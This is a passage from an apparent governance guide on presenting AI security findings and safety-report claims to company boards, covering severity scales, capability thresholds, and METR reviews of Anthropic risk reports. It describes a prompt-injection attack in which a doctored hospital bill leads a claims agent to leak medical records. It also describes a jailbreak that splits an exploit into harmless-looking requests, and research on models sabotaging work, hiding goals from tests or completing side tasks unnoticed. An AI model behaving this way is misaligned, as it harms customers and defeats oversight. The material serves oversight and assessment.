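Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Experience and knowledge of the CVSS documents explained less of the error than the questions did, so more training might not help much.

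The researchers picked questions that experts found difficult, and the volunteers worked from short descriptions, so disagreement over a typical flaw may be smaller. The study also predates version 4.0, which replaced one of the disputed questions. But the flaws were of very common types. If the insurer's critical findings fall from six to four between March and June, the change may come from the people doing the scoring.

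The analysts knew about these problems. In the survey, 85% called CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Both views are reasonable for people who spend about five minutes on each assessment and have a long list to sort.

#### Few flaws are ever exploited

Severity is also a poor guide to what attackers will do. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports, using figures from the security firm VulnCheck, that more than 100,000 flaws had public records for the year by mid-November and that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. The true share is probably higher, because the figure includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Even so, a company that rushes to fix every flaw with a high score will do much of that work on flaws nobody attacks.

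### EPSS and SSVC

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. A statistical model trained on past attacks updates the estimates daily. Suppose one flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS estimate of 0.1%, and another has a score of 7.5 and an estimate of 60%. If both are in systems that outsiders can reach, most companies should fix the second first.

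EPSS doesn't measure the harm an attack would do or estimate whether an attacker will choose a particular company. Small estimates can also add up to a large overall risk. If a company has 200 flaws with a 1% estimate each, and the chances are independent, the chance that attackers somewhere will exploit at least one of them within the month is about 87%. EPSS also covers only flaws in the public catalogue, which is a larger problem for AI testers. The hospital-bill attack on the insurer's agent has no entry there, and no record of past attacks exists from which to predict the next one.

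Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as a decision tree that ends in an action. They had criticised CVSS because nobody had justified its formula with evidence or theory. Wunder and colleagues note that Spring's group also criticised it for ignoring context and consequences for human life, for example when the flaw is in a medical device.

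A company that has to install repairs works through four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a working attack?
2. How exposed is the system to outsiders?
3. Can an attacker automate the attack?
4. What would it do to people's safety and to the organisation's essential work?

Each combination of answers leads to one of four instructions: defer the repair, do it at the next scheduled maintenance, do it sooner than that, or do it immediately.

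The insurer can use this method for AI findings even when there may be no patch. Nobody is known to be using the hospital-bill attack, but anyone with a policy can submit a bill, a program could submit hundreds, and a leak would expose medical records. Given those answers, the insurer's own decision tree might recommend "remove attachments within a week". Unlike a score of 6.5, that is a proposal directors can approve or reject.

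The tree still depends on judgement. Someone decided that exposure matters more in one branch than in another, and two testers may disagree about how exposed the agent is. But they are disagreeing about a stated fact, and a director who hears both answers can see whether they lead to different actions.

### Rating scales for AI flaws

Several organisations have written severity scales for AI. Each one leaves out something that a board is likely to need.

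OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has drafted an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Version 0.5, from 2025, starts with the CVSS base score. The analyst then scores each of ten features of the AI agent, such as its autonomy, tools and unpredictability, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula averages the total of these scores with the CVSS score and multiplies the result by a factor for how developed the known attacks are.

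Averaging can rank a critical flaw below a medium one. If the last factor is 1, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in an agent that scores 4 gets 6.9, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 in a very autonomous agent that scores 9 gets 7.0. Autonomy makes many flaws worse, but it is hard to see why a simple agent should make a critical flaw less serious. OWASP is still revising the scheme, so a board paper that uses it should name the version.

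Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems uses words instead of a formula. It sorts attacks by type, such as hidden instructions or theft of training data, then by their effect on security. Hidden instructions get the highest labels when they expose another person's data or trigger privileged actions without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the label is lower. The classification doesn't cover harmful text that a model writes for the person who asked for it.

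Anthropic has proposed a scale for a different problem, which is how serious it is when somebody finds a jailbreak for cyberattacks. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
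- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

If a finding gives attackers nothing new, the assessors rate it 0 and stop. Otherwise they add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it because the problem can't be fixed soon, or because a narrow jailbreak has produced something dangerous by itself, such as a previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

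Anthropic illustrates the first point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell just before the flaw became public in December 2021 would have rated highly, since no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a rating on this scale needs to include the date it was assigned.

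A board can compare the three schemes on four things that affect its decisions:

| | OWASP (version 0.5) | Microsoft | Anthropic (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeatability:** how often does the attack work? | Counts unpredictability as a feature of the agent, without a measured rate | No success rate | Partly, because unreliable output lowers the score |
| **Reach:** how many people could it harm? | Indirectly, through the agent's tools and connections | Whether other users are exposed, but not how many | Counts kinds of attack, not victims |
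| **Real help:** how much does the output add to what an attacker could already do? | No | No | Yes, and a score of zero ends the assessment |
| **Reversibility:** can anyone undo the harm? | No separate score | No separate score | No, though a slow repair can raise the level |

Under Microsoft's approach, the hospital bill attack would get the same label whether it worked 7% or 70% of the time. None of the scales would distinguish an agent that leaks medical records, which can't be undone, from one that issues a refund the company can cancel the next morning. The insurer's red team can add the attack's success rate and whether the harm is reversible in one sentence, without creating a fourth scale.

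Labels from these scales also appear in documents for outsiders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It describes such a jailbreak as one that is easy to find and use, works for many attacks, and affects a model that gives attackers a lot of help. A jailbreak that was hard to find but otherwise just as bad might not qualify, so a customer's board should ask about the next severity level down.

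### Capability thresholds are not risk levels

A severity rating describes a flaw, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do, usually before accounting for safeguards. The two are easy to confuse because both use words like "critical". In CVSS, "critical" means a score of at least 9.0, and at Anthropic it is the top severity level for a jailbreak. OpenAI uses it for a capability level, and Google DeepMind includes it in the name of every capability threshold.

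| Label | What a model at this level could do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Make existing routes to severe harm easier, for example by helping a person with basic training to make a known biological weapon | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Open routes to severe harm that didn't exist before | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards | Security and release measures suited to the level |
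| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters, access controls, and security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Take the place of the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind | A separate judgement about stronger safeguards |

The OpenAI definitions come from its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Since July 2025, OpenAI has released models that it treats as High in biology, with safeguards, but a director could easily read "High" as a reason to stop a launch.

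Reading the label as a risk level can overstate or understate the risk. A model above a threshold may pose little risk if its safeguards work and few people can use it. For example, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and judges the remaining catastrophic risk as low but not negligible. If a developer releases a model just below the threshold with no safeguards, it may pose more risk than a well-safeguarded model above it.

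Risk can also rise without a new capability. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents.

#### What "below the threshold" covers

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, but the evidence is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the score for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Testers found that it produced few original ideas, gave overly optimistic assessments of its plans, and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch.

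In another exercise, five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those two teams scored slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the others, and the best of the other three teams beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

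This was a small test on a defensive problem, and the model's weaknesses support Anthropic's conclusion. But the results also show that the model gives a lot of help, and Anthropic kept the extra restrictions on biology research that it had applied to the previous model. A board paper that reported only "below CB-2" would leave out both the help and the restrictions.

#### Moving the threshold

The conclusion also depends on the definition, which Anthropic revised on 26 May 2026 in version 3.3 of its scaling policy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for new weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web adds that, by Anthropic's account, its models may give significant uplift to the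 relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold.

Anthropic said the new wording more closely follows the threat it is concerned about. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company policies, notes in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic described the revision as a clarification, not a change of substance. There is a good argument for the new wording. "Significantly help" is vague enough to cover a good search engine, and if the shortage of top experts is what prevents new weapons, a developer should watch for models that can replace those experts.

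The argument against the change is that the new standard is harder to reach, and Anthropic adopted it when its models were approaching the old one. A developer that must pay for stronger safeguards after declaring that a threshold has been reached has a reason not to declare it. Anthropic has acknowledged a problem of this kind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company justified the larger rewrite of its policy in February partly by saying the old version created perverse incentives.

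Directors need to know that "below CB-2" meant different things in April and June, but they don't have to decide which motive prevailed. The paper should give the result under both definitions for at least one reporting period, as a company does with its accounts when it changes an accounting rule.

Vague thresholds are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

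The assessment covers only what the companies promise in their documents, and a standard borrowed from nuclear power may be too strict for such a young field. But Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders need a log of changes to tell sensible revisions from weakened commitments. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with most new versions of its policy.

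#### Progress below the line

An unchanged rating can hide a lot of change. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the next system card, from November, in which Anthropic again placed the new model below CB-2. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without Mythos 5.2. The estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

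Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without an answer, each new model can be slightly better than the last and still get the same label. A board can ask the testers to write down, before the next test, which result would change their conclusion, such as a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 from a team without specialists. The board would then see how far the latest result is from that score, and the testers would find it harder to change the threshold afterwards.

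### Findings that combine

Ratings usually apply to one finding at a time, but an attacker can use several together. The furniture shop's red team might report three findings, all rated medium:

1. The agent reveals whether an email address belongs to a customer with an open order.
2. It accepts a postcode as proof of identity.
3. It changes the delivery address on an order that is about to ship.

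None of these flaws harms the shop much alone, but together they let a thief redirect other people's furniture. If the three steps work 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, independently of each other, the whole theft works 12% of the time. A thief who tries it on 50 customers is almost certain to succeed at least once. If the shop reports only "high" and "critical" findings to its board, the directors will never hear about this risk.

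Tests of Fable 5.1 showed a similar pattern. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, the testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as repairs, explanations and small utilities, without revealing the target or the goal. In four of those sessions, they got a working attack after a second, weaker model supplied the missing steps.

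Anthropic points out that these successes needed a lot of manual work, and expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little. To test this, a board should ask for the results of running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks. The individual requests can't show how much Fable 5.1 added, because each one was harmless.

A risk matrix doesn't help here either, since there is no rule for how many amber findings equal a red one. Counting labels is just as unreliable. On a scale where each level is five times as serious as the one below, a single level 4 finding outweighs 20 at level 2, but a slide that reports "1 critical, 20 medium" gives the opposite impression. Anthropic's draft scale handles combinations better than most because it lets assessors raise a jailbreak's level when it links with other open findings, though somebody still has to notice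 the link.

To look for links between findings, the red team can start with the few outcomes the board most wants to prevent, list the steps an attacker would need to cause each one, and mark the open findings that supply those steps. The team should then test the whole path, because the steps may not be independent. Finding these links often reduces the repair work too. The shop can stop the theft by refusing to change addresses after payment, and leave the other two findings in the engineers' queue.

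### When to show a rating

Severity ratings should stay in the engineers' queue unless the board needs them. The board most clearly needs a rating when it triggers something, such as a safeguard that company policy requires at a capability threshold, or a contractual deadline for repairing critical flaws. Directors may also need a rating that a regulator, customer or journalist is already using. Otherwise, the board paper can give the facts without the rating.

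Before showing ratings to the board, the company should check whether its testers agree on them. Two people can separately rate 20 old findings without seeing the original labels. If they disagree on a third of them, a quarterly chart of critical findings is mostly noise. When a disputed finding matters to a decision, the board should see both ratings and why they differ.

When a rating does go to the board, these should be next to it:

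- **The scale, its version and the date.** If the definition has changed since the last report, the paper gives the result under the old one too.
- **The measured result, with its denominator.** The paper states whether the safeguards were on.
- **The harm, in numbers of people or money.** It also states whether anyone could undo it.
- **The distance to the next level.** The testers name the result that would change the label.
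- **Any other open findings on the same path.** If the combined path is worse than its parts, the path comes first and gets its own statement.
- **The action and its date.** A rating that leads to no action probably doesn't belong in the paper.

For the insurer, "Prompt injection in claims agent: MEDIUM" could become: "Two testers agreed on a rating of medium on our 2026 scale. A doctored bill got customers' files out in 1 of 200 attempts with the mail filter and the clerk in place. Without them, the agent obeyed the bill's hidden instruction in 14 of 200 attempts. A leaked medical record can't be taken back. We would rate this high if a second file got out in the next 200 attempts. We will remove attachments on 15 March unless the board votes to accept the risk."

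## Published AI assurance reports and whether their summaries match the evidence

The travel insurer's directors can ask their own red team why it rated the hospital-bill attack "medium", but they can't question the people who tested the model that the claims agent runs on. For that, they depend on the assurance reports that the developer and outside reviewers publish. Some of these run to more than a hundred pages, and a director with a dozen other papers to read may read only the summary.

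### What directors can learn from the opening pages

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a change log and a numbered list of the seven most important things to know about the model's safety. The first is that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The fifth is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

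The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) is much less useful. OpenAI lists the models' capability levels and then assures readers that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". A director can't tell from this how much risk remains, or who decided it was small enough.

Most of the Astra list compares the model with Sol, so a director learns whether risk rose or fell but not how much is left. For example, OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, but the list doesn't give the number of flags.

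The change log is useful because published results can change after release. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A company that had copied the old values into a board paper would need to know this. Anthropic keeps a similar log in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A board paper that quotes a system card should give the date of the version it quotes.

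Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covers all of the company's models and safeguards, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic plans to publish a new one every three to six months. A director who read exactly two pages would see the cover and part of the table of contents. The summary is a table with a column for each of four catastrophic risks, and the ratings are in its last row, on page 10:

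- sabotage by AI models: "very low but not negligible"
- automated research: "very low"
- known chemical and biological weapons: "very low but not negligible"
- new chemical and biological weapons: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty"

Above each rating, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do, and which safeguards are in place. This separates the threat model, the capability judgement and the residual risk, which few board papers do. But the summary gives no probability for "very low" or "low".

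For sabotage, Anthropic argues from numbered claims, which it also set out in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The four claims are roughly these:

1. Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
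2. Tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
4. The model's limited ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans, together with the safeguards, would make serious harm very difficult.

Numbering helps a reader see how the claims depend on each other. If a director doubts the third claim, the second provides much less assurance, because a model that could hide its goals would pass the tests anyway.

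In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* after a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report examines the risk that AI agents working inside these companies will deliberately cause harm. Before the summary, METR gives the dates of the assessment, 16 February to 16 March, and states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted, except where noted. This tells a director how old the evidence is and whether much is missing. METR (2026) groups its six main findings under means, motive and opportunity, a scheme that non-specialists can follow.

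Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report* for governments. It opens with a page of developments since the previous edition and a summary for policymakers, in which many paragraphs start with their main point in bold. The report acknowledges weak evidence, noting for instance that crimes using AI-generated content are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can lock in measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave people unprotected. Boards face the same dilemma. But the report covers AI in general and recommends no policies, so the insurer's directors can use it only as background.

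Each opening leaves a director with something to ask:

| Report | What the opening gives | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra system card | The capability level in plain words, several improvements and one deterioration | How many failures remain, and is that within our limit? |
| Anthropic's February Risk Report | Four threats, with the safeguards and a rating for each | What does "very low" mean, and which evidence does it depend on? |
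| METR's Frontier Risk Report | The dates, the companies and a statement about redactions | What has changed since March? |
| The International AI Safety Report | General trends and gaps in the evidence | Does any of this apply to the product we use? |

For one of Anthropic's ratings, METR has published enough detail to answer the question about evidence.

### The rating for automated research

Anthropic is concerned that AI could automate research and greatly speed up progress in fields such as energy, robotics, cyberwarfare and AI itself. This could upset the balance of power between or within countries. If the AI had dangerous goals of its own, it could also lead to a catastrophe that no human intended. Anthropic wrote that the value at stake could be a multiple of that in any of the other threats, so a mistake in this rating would be especially serious.

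The case for "very low" is that Opus 4.6 can't do the work of whole teams of scientists. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields and compared the model with an entry-level researcher at the company. If the model can't do that person's job, it presumably can't replace a whole team.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 were no longer conclusive. The model solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems, which left plenty of room for improvement. But it scored at or near the maximum on most of one set of internal research tasks, so that set could no longer show how much further its abilities went. On another set, it scored 0.613, and the tasks' designer had judged that only a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also looked for signs that its models were improving faster than before. Its best estimate, held with low confidence,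 was that progress had been fairly steady.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own technical staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model take actions).

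#### From 16 answers to two words

At each stage between the survey and the summary, the result came to look more certain:

| Stage | What a board could have read | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | Eleven of 16 staff put the chance below 50%. Five gave other answers. | The lowest option was "unlikely", meaning under 50%, so nobody could choose "1%". |
| Follow-up | Fifteen put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up. One never answered directly. | Anthropic followed up with the five whose answers implied more risk. |
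| Body of the report | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." | The missing answer became a no. The follow-ups and the word "modest" dropped out. |
| Summary | The model is "far from being able to fully automate" research, and the risk is "very low". | The survey dropped out, along with the 0.613. |

The biggest problem was that the answer options were too coarse. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 49%. Anthropic could have written the same sentence if all 15 had privately put the chance at 40%.

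The follow-up with the five was reasonable, but asking all 16 again would have been fairer. Anthropic said in the system card that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. If people misread a question, it is better to correct their answers than to count them. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had read only summaries of the exchanges. But some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, and nobody would have found out, because their answers gave no cause for concern.

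The missing answer is a smaller problem numerically, because it involves one person in 16. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it is a reason to report 15 answers, and readers cannot tell from the word "none" that an answer is missing. Leaving out "modest" also made the result sound slightly stronger, because staff had not ruled out what the model might do after major improvements.

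Anthropic's wording also varied within the report. In the body, it wrote that the model was "not at (or very close to)" the point of full automation. A little later it wrote "far from", but added that this was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests. The summary repeats "far from" without that caveat. Anthropic also wrote in the body that the evidence was enough to consider the risk "low" for the time being, then called the risk "very low" two pages later.

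The marketing blog SmarterX (2026) then repeated the claim, saying that none of the 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Its readers could not tell from this that an employee who put the chance at 49% would have been counted as not believing it.

#### An accurate version

Anthropic could have given its board something like this:

> We asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. At first, 11 put the chance below 50% and five gave other answers. We contacted those five, and four then put it below 50%, while one never answered directly. The survey had no lower option, so it can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. One of our tests was meant to rule this ability out, but the model scored slightly too high for that.

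This takes about 90 words instead of 13. It would support saying that most of the staff consulted doubted the model was ready, but not a rating of "very low".

A board would learn more from the explanations staff gave in the survey than from the count of responses. Staff explained that the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks, lacked the organisational knowledge needed to set priorities, and struggled to revise its plans when it received new information. These weaknesses are specific enough to test.

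### What METR concluded

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on that evidence alone.

METR changed its mind because of outside evidence, which came from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. Anthropic also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this material helpful but not sufficient without the outside evidence.

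The months of public use can't justify the original decision, however, because when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, nobody could know that the spring would pass without such reports. A director who hears that a reviewer agreed with a rating should ask whether the reviewer relied on evidence that the company had at the time.

METR also criticised the reasoning that led from the survey to the rating. Anthropic had argued only that full automation was out of reach, but AI could speed up research enormously, for example by running all the experiments and analysing the results, while humans still chose its direction. (By August Anthropic was reporting signs of acceleration in automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).) METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early indicator for other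 fields, but wanted an explicit argument for it.

On partial automation, staff in Anthropic's own survey estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling of output. METR is sceptical of such estimates because its controlled trials with software developers found that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly. If staff misjudge what the model does for them today, their answers about whether it could replace a researcher in three months with better software are also unlikely to be reliable.

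METR's suggestions for the next survey are easy to adopt. Anthropic could let people give any percentage, or add an option such as "very unlikely", meaning under 1%. It could also survey more people, report how much each had used the model, and use more neutral wording. The opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for deciding whether stricter safeguards were due, and the key question was under a label about abilities "we don't expect to see".

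### How METR grades a claim

METR breaks a report into its main claims and gives each one three separate marks. Adequacy of information is about whether the company has explained its evidence clearly and included what it easily could. Analytical rigour is about whether the reasoning supports the claim. Agreement is METR's own view of whether the claim is true, using evidence from any source. These are its marks for the automated-research section, with the claims shortened:

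| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now. | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices. | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
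| If Anthropic becomes less confident that the model can't automate research, it will need to write fuller reports. | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether Anthropic's argument was enough to call the risk even low. A single overall mark would have hidden this difference. If a company reaches the right conclusion without showing adequate reasons for it, it may be wrong next time without noticing.

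These marks come from the second of two versions that METR sent to Anthropic on 27 April. In the first, which reviewed the report as it stood, METR also found a significant issue with the adequacy of information, because Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In the second, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the count and restore the word "modest", so it removed both issues. METR recommends that readers use the first version. A director who saw only the table in the second would think that Anthropic had presented its evidence well from the start.

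METR grades each issue by whether it would change the conclusion:

| Grade | Meaning | Examples from this review |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the main conclusion | The small sample, the leading wording, the follow-up with only five people |
| Significant | Casts real doubt on a claim, but METR still accepts the main conclusion | The lowest option of under 50%, the missing argument about partial automation |
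| Critical | Likely to change the main conclusion | None |

This scale avoids the main fault of most severity ratings because its labels relate directly to the decision. A director who reads "critical" knows that the conclusion is in doubt.

A drawback of this grading is that it depends on what else the reviewer knows. METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would probably have graded some issues as critical if the answers had been unsatisfactory. A grade of "no critical issues" therefore means that METR accepted the report's conclusion, but it is weak evidence that the report itself proved it. A reviewer who knew less about Opus 4.6 could grade the same report more harshly.

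METR graded the survey's sample of 16 as a minor issue, which seems generous. Even if all 16 had answered "unlikely" straight away, by the rule of three, nearly a fifth of similar staff could still disagree. But a larger sample wouldn't have helped much while the lowest answer option was 50%, so METR was right to treat the options as the more serious problem.

### Three reviews with the same verdict

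METR had reviewed Anthropic's work twice before, both times on sabotage. It agreed with the company's overall rating each time, but its opinion of the evidence got worse:

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Sabotage | Sabotage | Automated research |
| Models | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| Anthropic's rating | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
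| Did METR agree? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was the report's own evidence enough? | Yes | METR found several supporting claims weak. | No |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged that the evidence for the most important parts of the argument was rigorous enough to support the conclusion. METR's main disagreement with the report was that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of misaligned reasoning without the tests making this obvious, though METR thought this unlikely. At the time, METR called the middle grade on its scale "non-critical", which is easier to misread as "unimportant" than the later term, "significant issues".

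The published October review also looks milder than METR's first reaction. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic revised its report and answered many of METR's questions. This was good for the report, but a reader of the final version can't see most of what the review changed.

In March, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, one of the original submission and one of a revised version. In the first, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found significant issues with the reasoning for the claim about training methods and only "mostly" agreed with it. After the revision, METR marked that claim as sufficient and agreed with it. Its marks for the other three claims didn't change, including "uncertain" for the claim that the model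 couldn't hide dangerous goals from the tests. The report's second claim depends on that one, although METR agreed that the tests had found no such goals.

By March METR was already relying partly on outside evidence. It wrote that weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident had made it more confident in its conclusion. It also objected that the main evidence that the model's independent abilities were limited was a small staff survey, apparently the same one Anthropic used for automated research. If so, the two ratings in Anthropic's summary table were less independent than they looked, because a fault in the survey would weaken both.

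The March review shows how one error can affect trust in a whole document. Anthropic had reported that, when told to complete suspicious side tasks, Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at doing so unnoticed. Anthropic later told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

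The three reviews are not a controlled comparison, because the models differ, the May review covers another risk, and METR may have become stricter with practice. But a plausible reason for the trend is that much of Anthropic's case depends on what its models can't do, and that gets harder to support as models improve and the tests become too easy. A director who heard only that METR had agreed three times in a row would not know about the trend.

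### How to trace a summary sentence to its evidence

METR took more than seven weeks to review a five-page section, with access to private material and to Anthropic's staff. The insurer can't do that for every document it receives, but it can check the few sentences that matter to a decision. A developer's staff can do the same with a draft before it goes to their board. The checker should be someone who didn't write the summary.

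1. **Pick the sentences.** Mark each one that would change the board's vote if it turned out to be wrong. There are rarely more than five or six.
2. **Find the matching passage in the body.** Copy it next to the summary sentence and compare the two word by word. Look for a stronger adjective, a missing caveat or a missing condition such as "modest".
3. **Find the original result.** For a test, write down the number of attempts, the model version and whether the safeguards were on. For a survey, write down the exact question, the options, the first answers and anything that happened to those answers later.
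4. **Look for results that point the other way.** Anthropic's score of 0.613 was in the body of its report, one page before the survey result.
5. **Write the strongest sentence that this evidence supports by itself.** Leave out anything the checker knows from elsewhere.
6. **List every other conclusion that uses the same evidence.** In its October review, METR asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. If one survey supports two ratings, the board should know.
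7. **Grade the difference between the two sentences.** METR's three grades work well here, with the board's vote in place of the report's conclusion. Record separately whether the checker agrees with the original sentence, and why.

If the grade is critical, the company should rewrite the summary before the directors see it. If the grade is significant, the company should add the missing condition to the sentence that makes the claim. Sometimes the insurer can't trace a claim to its evidence because the developer hasn't published the result. The insurer can then ask the developer for it and, if no answer comes, tell the board that the claim is the supplier's own and that the insurer could not trace it.

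Many summary sentences will match the evidence. Suppose the insurer is considering moving its claims agent to Astra and checks OpenAI's statement that the model is "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". In the body of the card, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions on OpenAI's internal tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures therefore fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000, which justifies "significantly".

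The trace also shows that OpenAI used the same automated approach to attack the model in training and in these tests, so a fraudster with different methods might succeed more often. The result is also an average over single queries, whereas the insurer expects about 80 doctored documents a year. If each document independently had that average chance of working, the chance of at least one fooling the agent in a year would be about 15%, down from about 95% at the old rate. The insurer could then write in its paper: "In OpenAI's own tests, about 2 in 1,000 hidden instructions worked, down from 38. We have not yet tried our hospital bills on this model."

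## Reporting incidents, failed safeguards and changed ratings

Tracing a summary to its evidence can take days, which is fine for a quarterly board paper. Directors need to hear sooner, before anyone has all the facts, if a system may have harmed somebody outside the company, a safeguard turns out to have been off, or testers no longer believe a rating they gave the board. Anthropic had to report all three in the summer of 2026.

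### Incidents and their denominators

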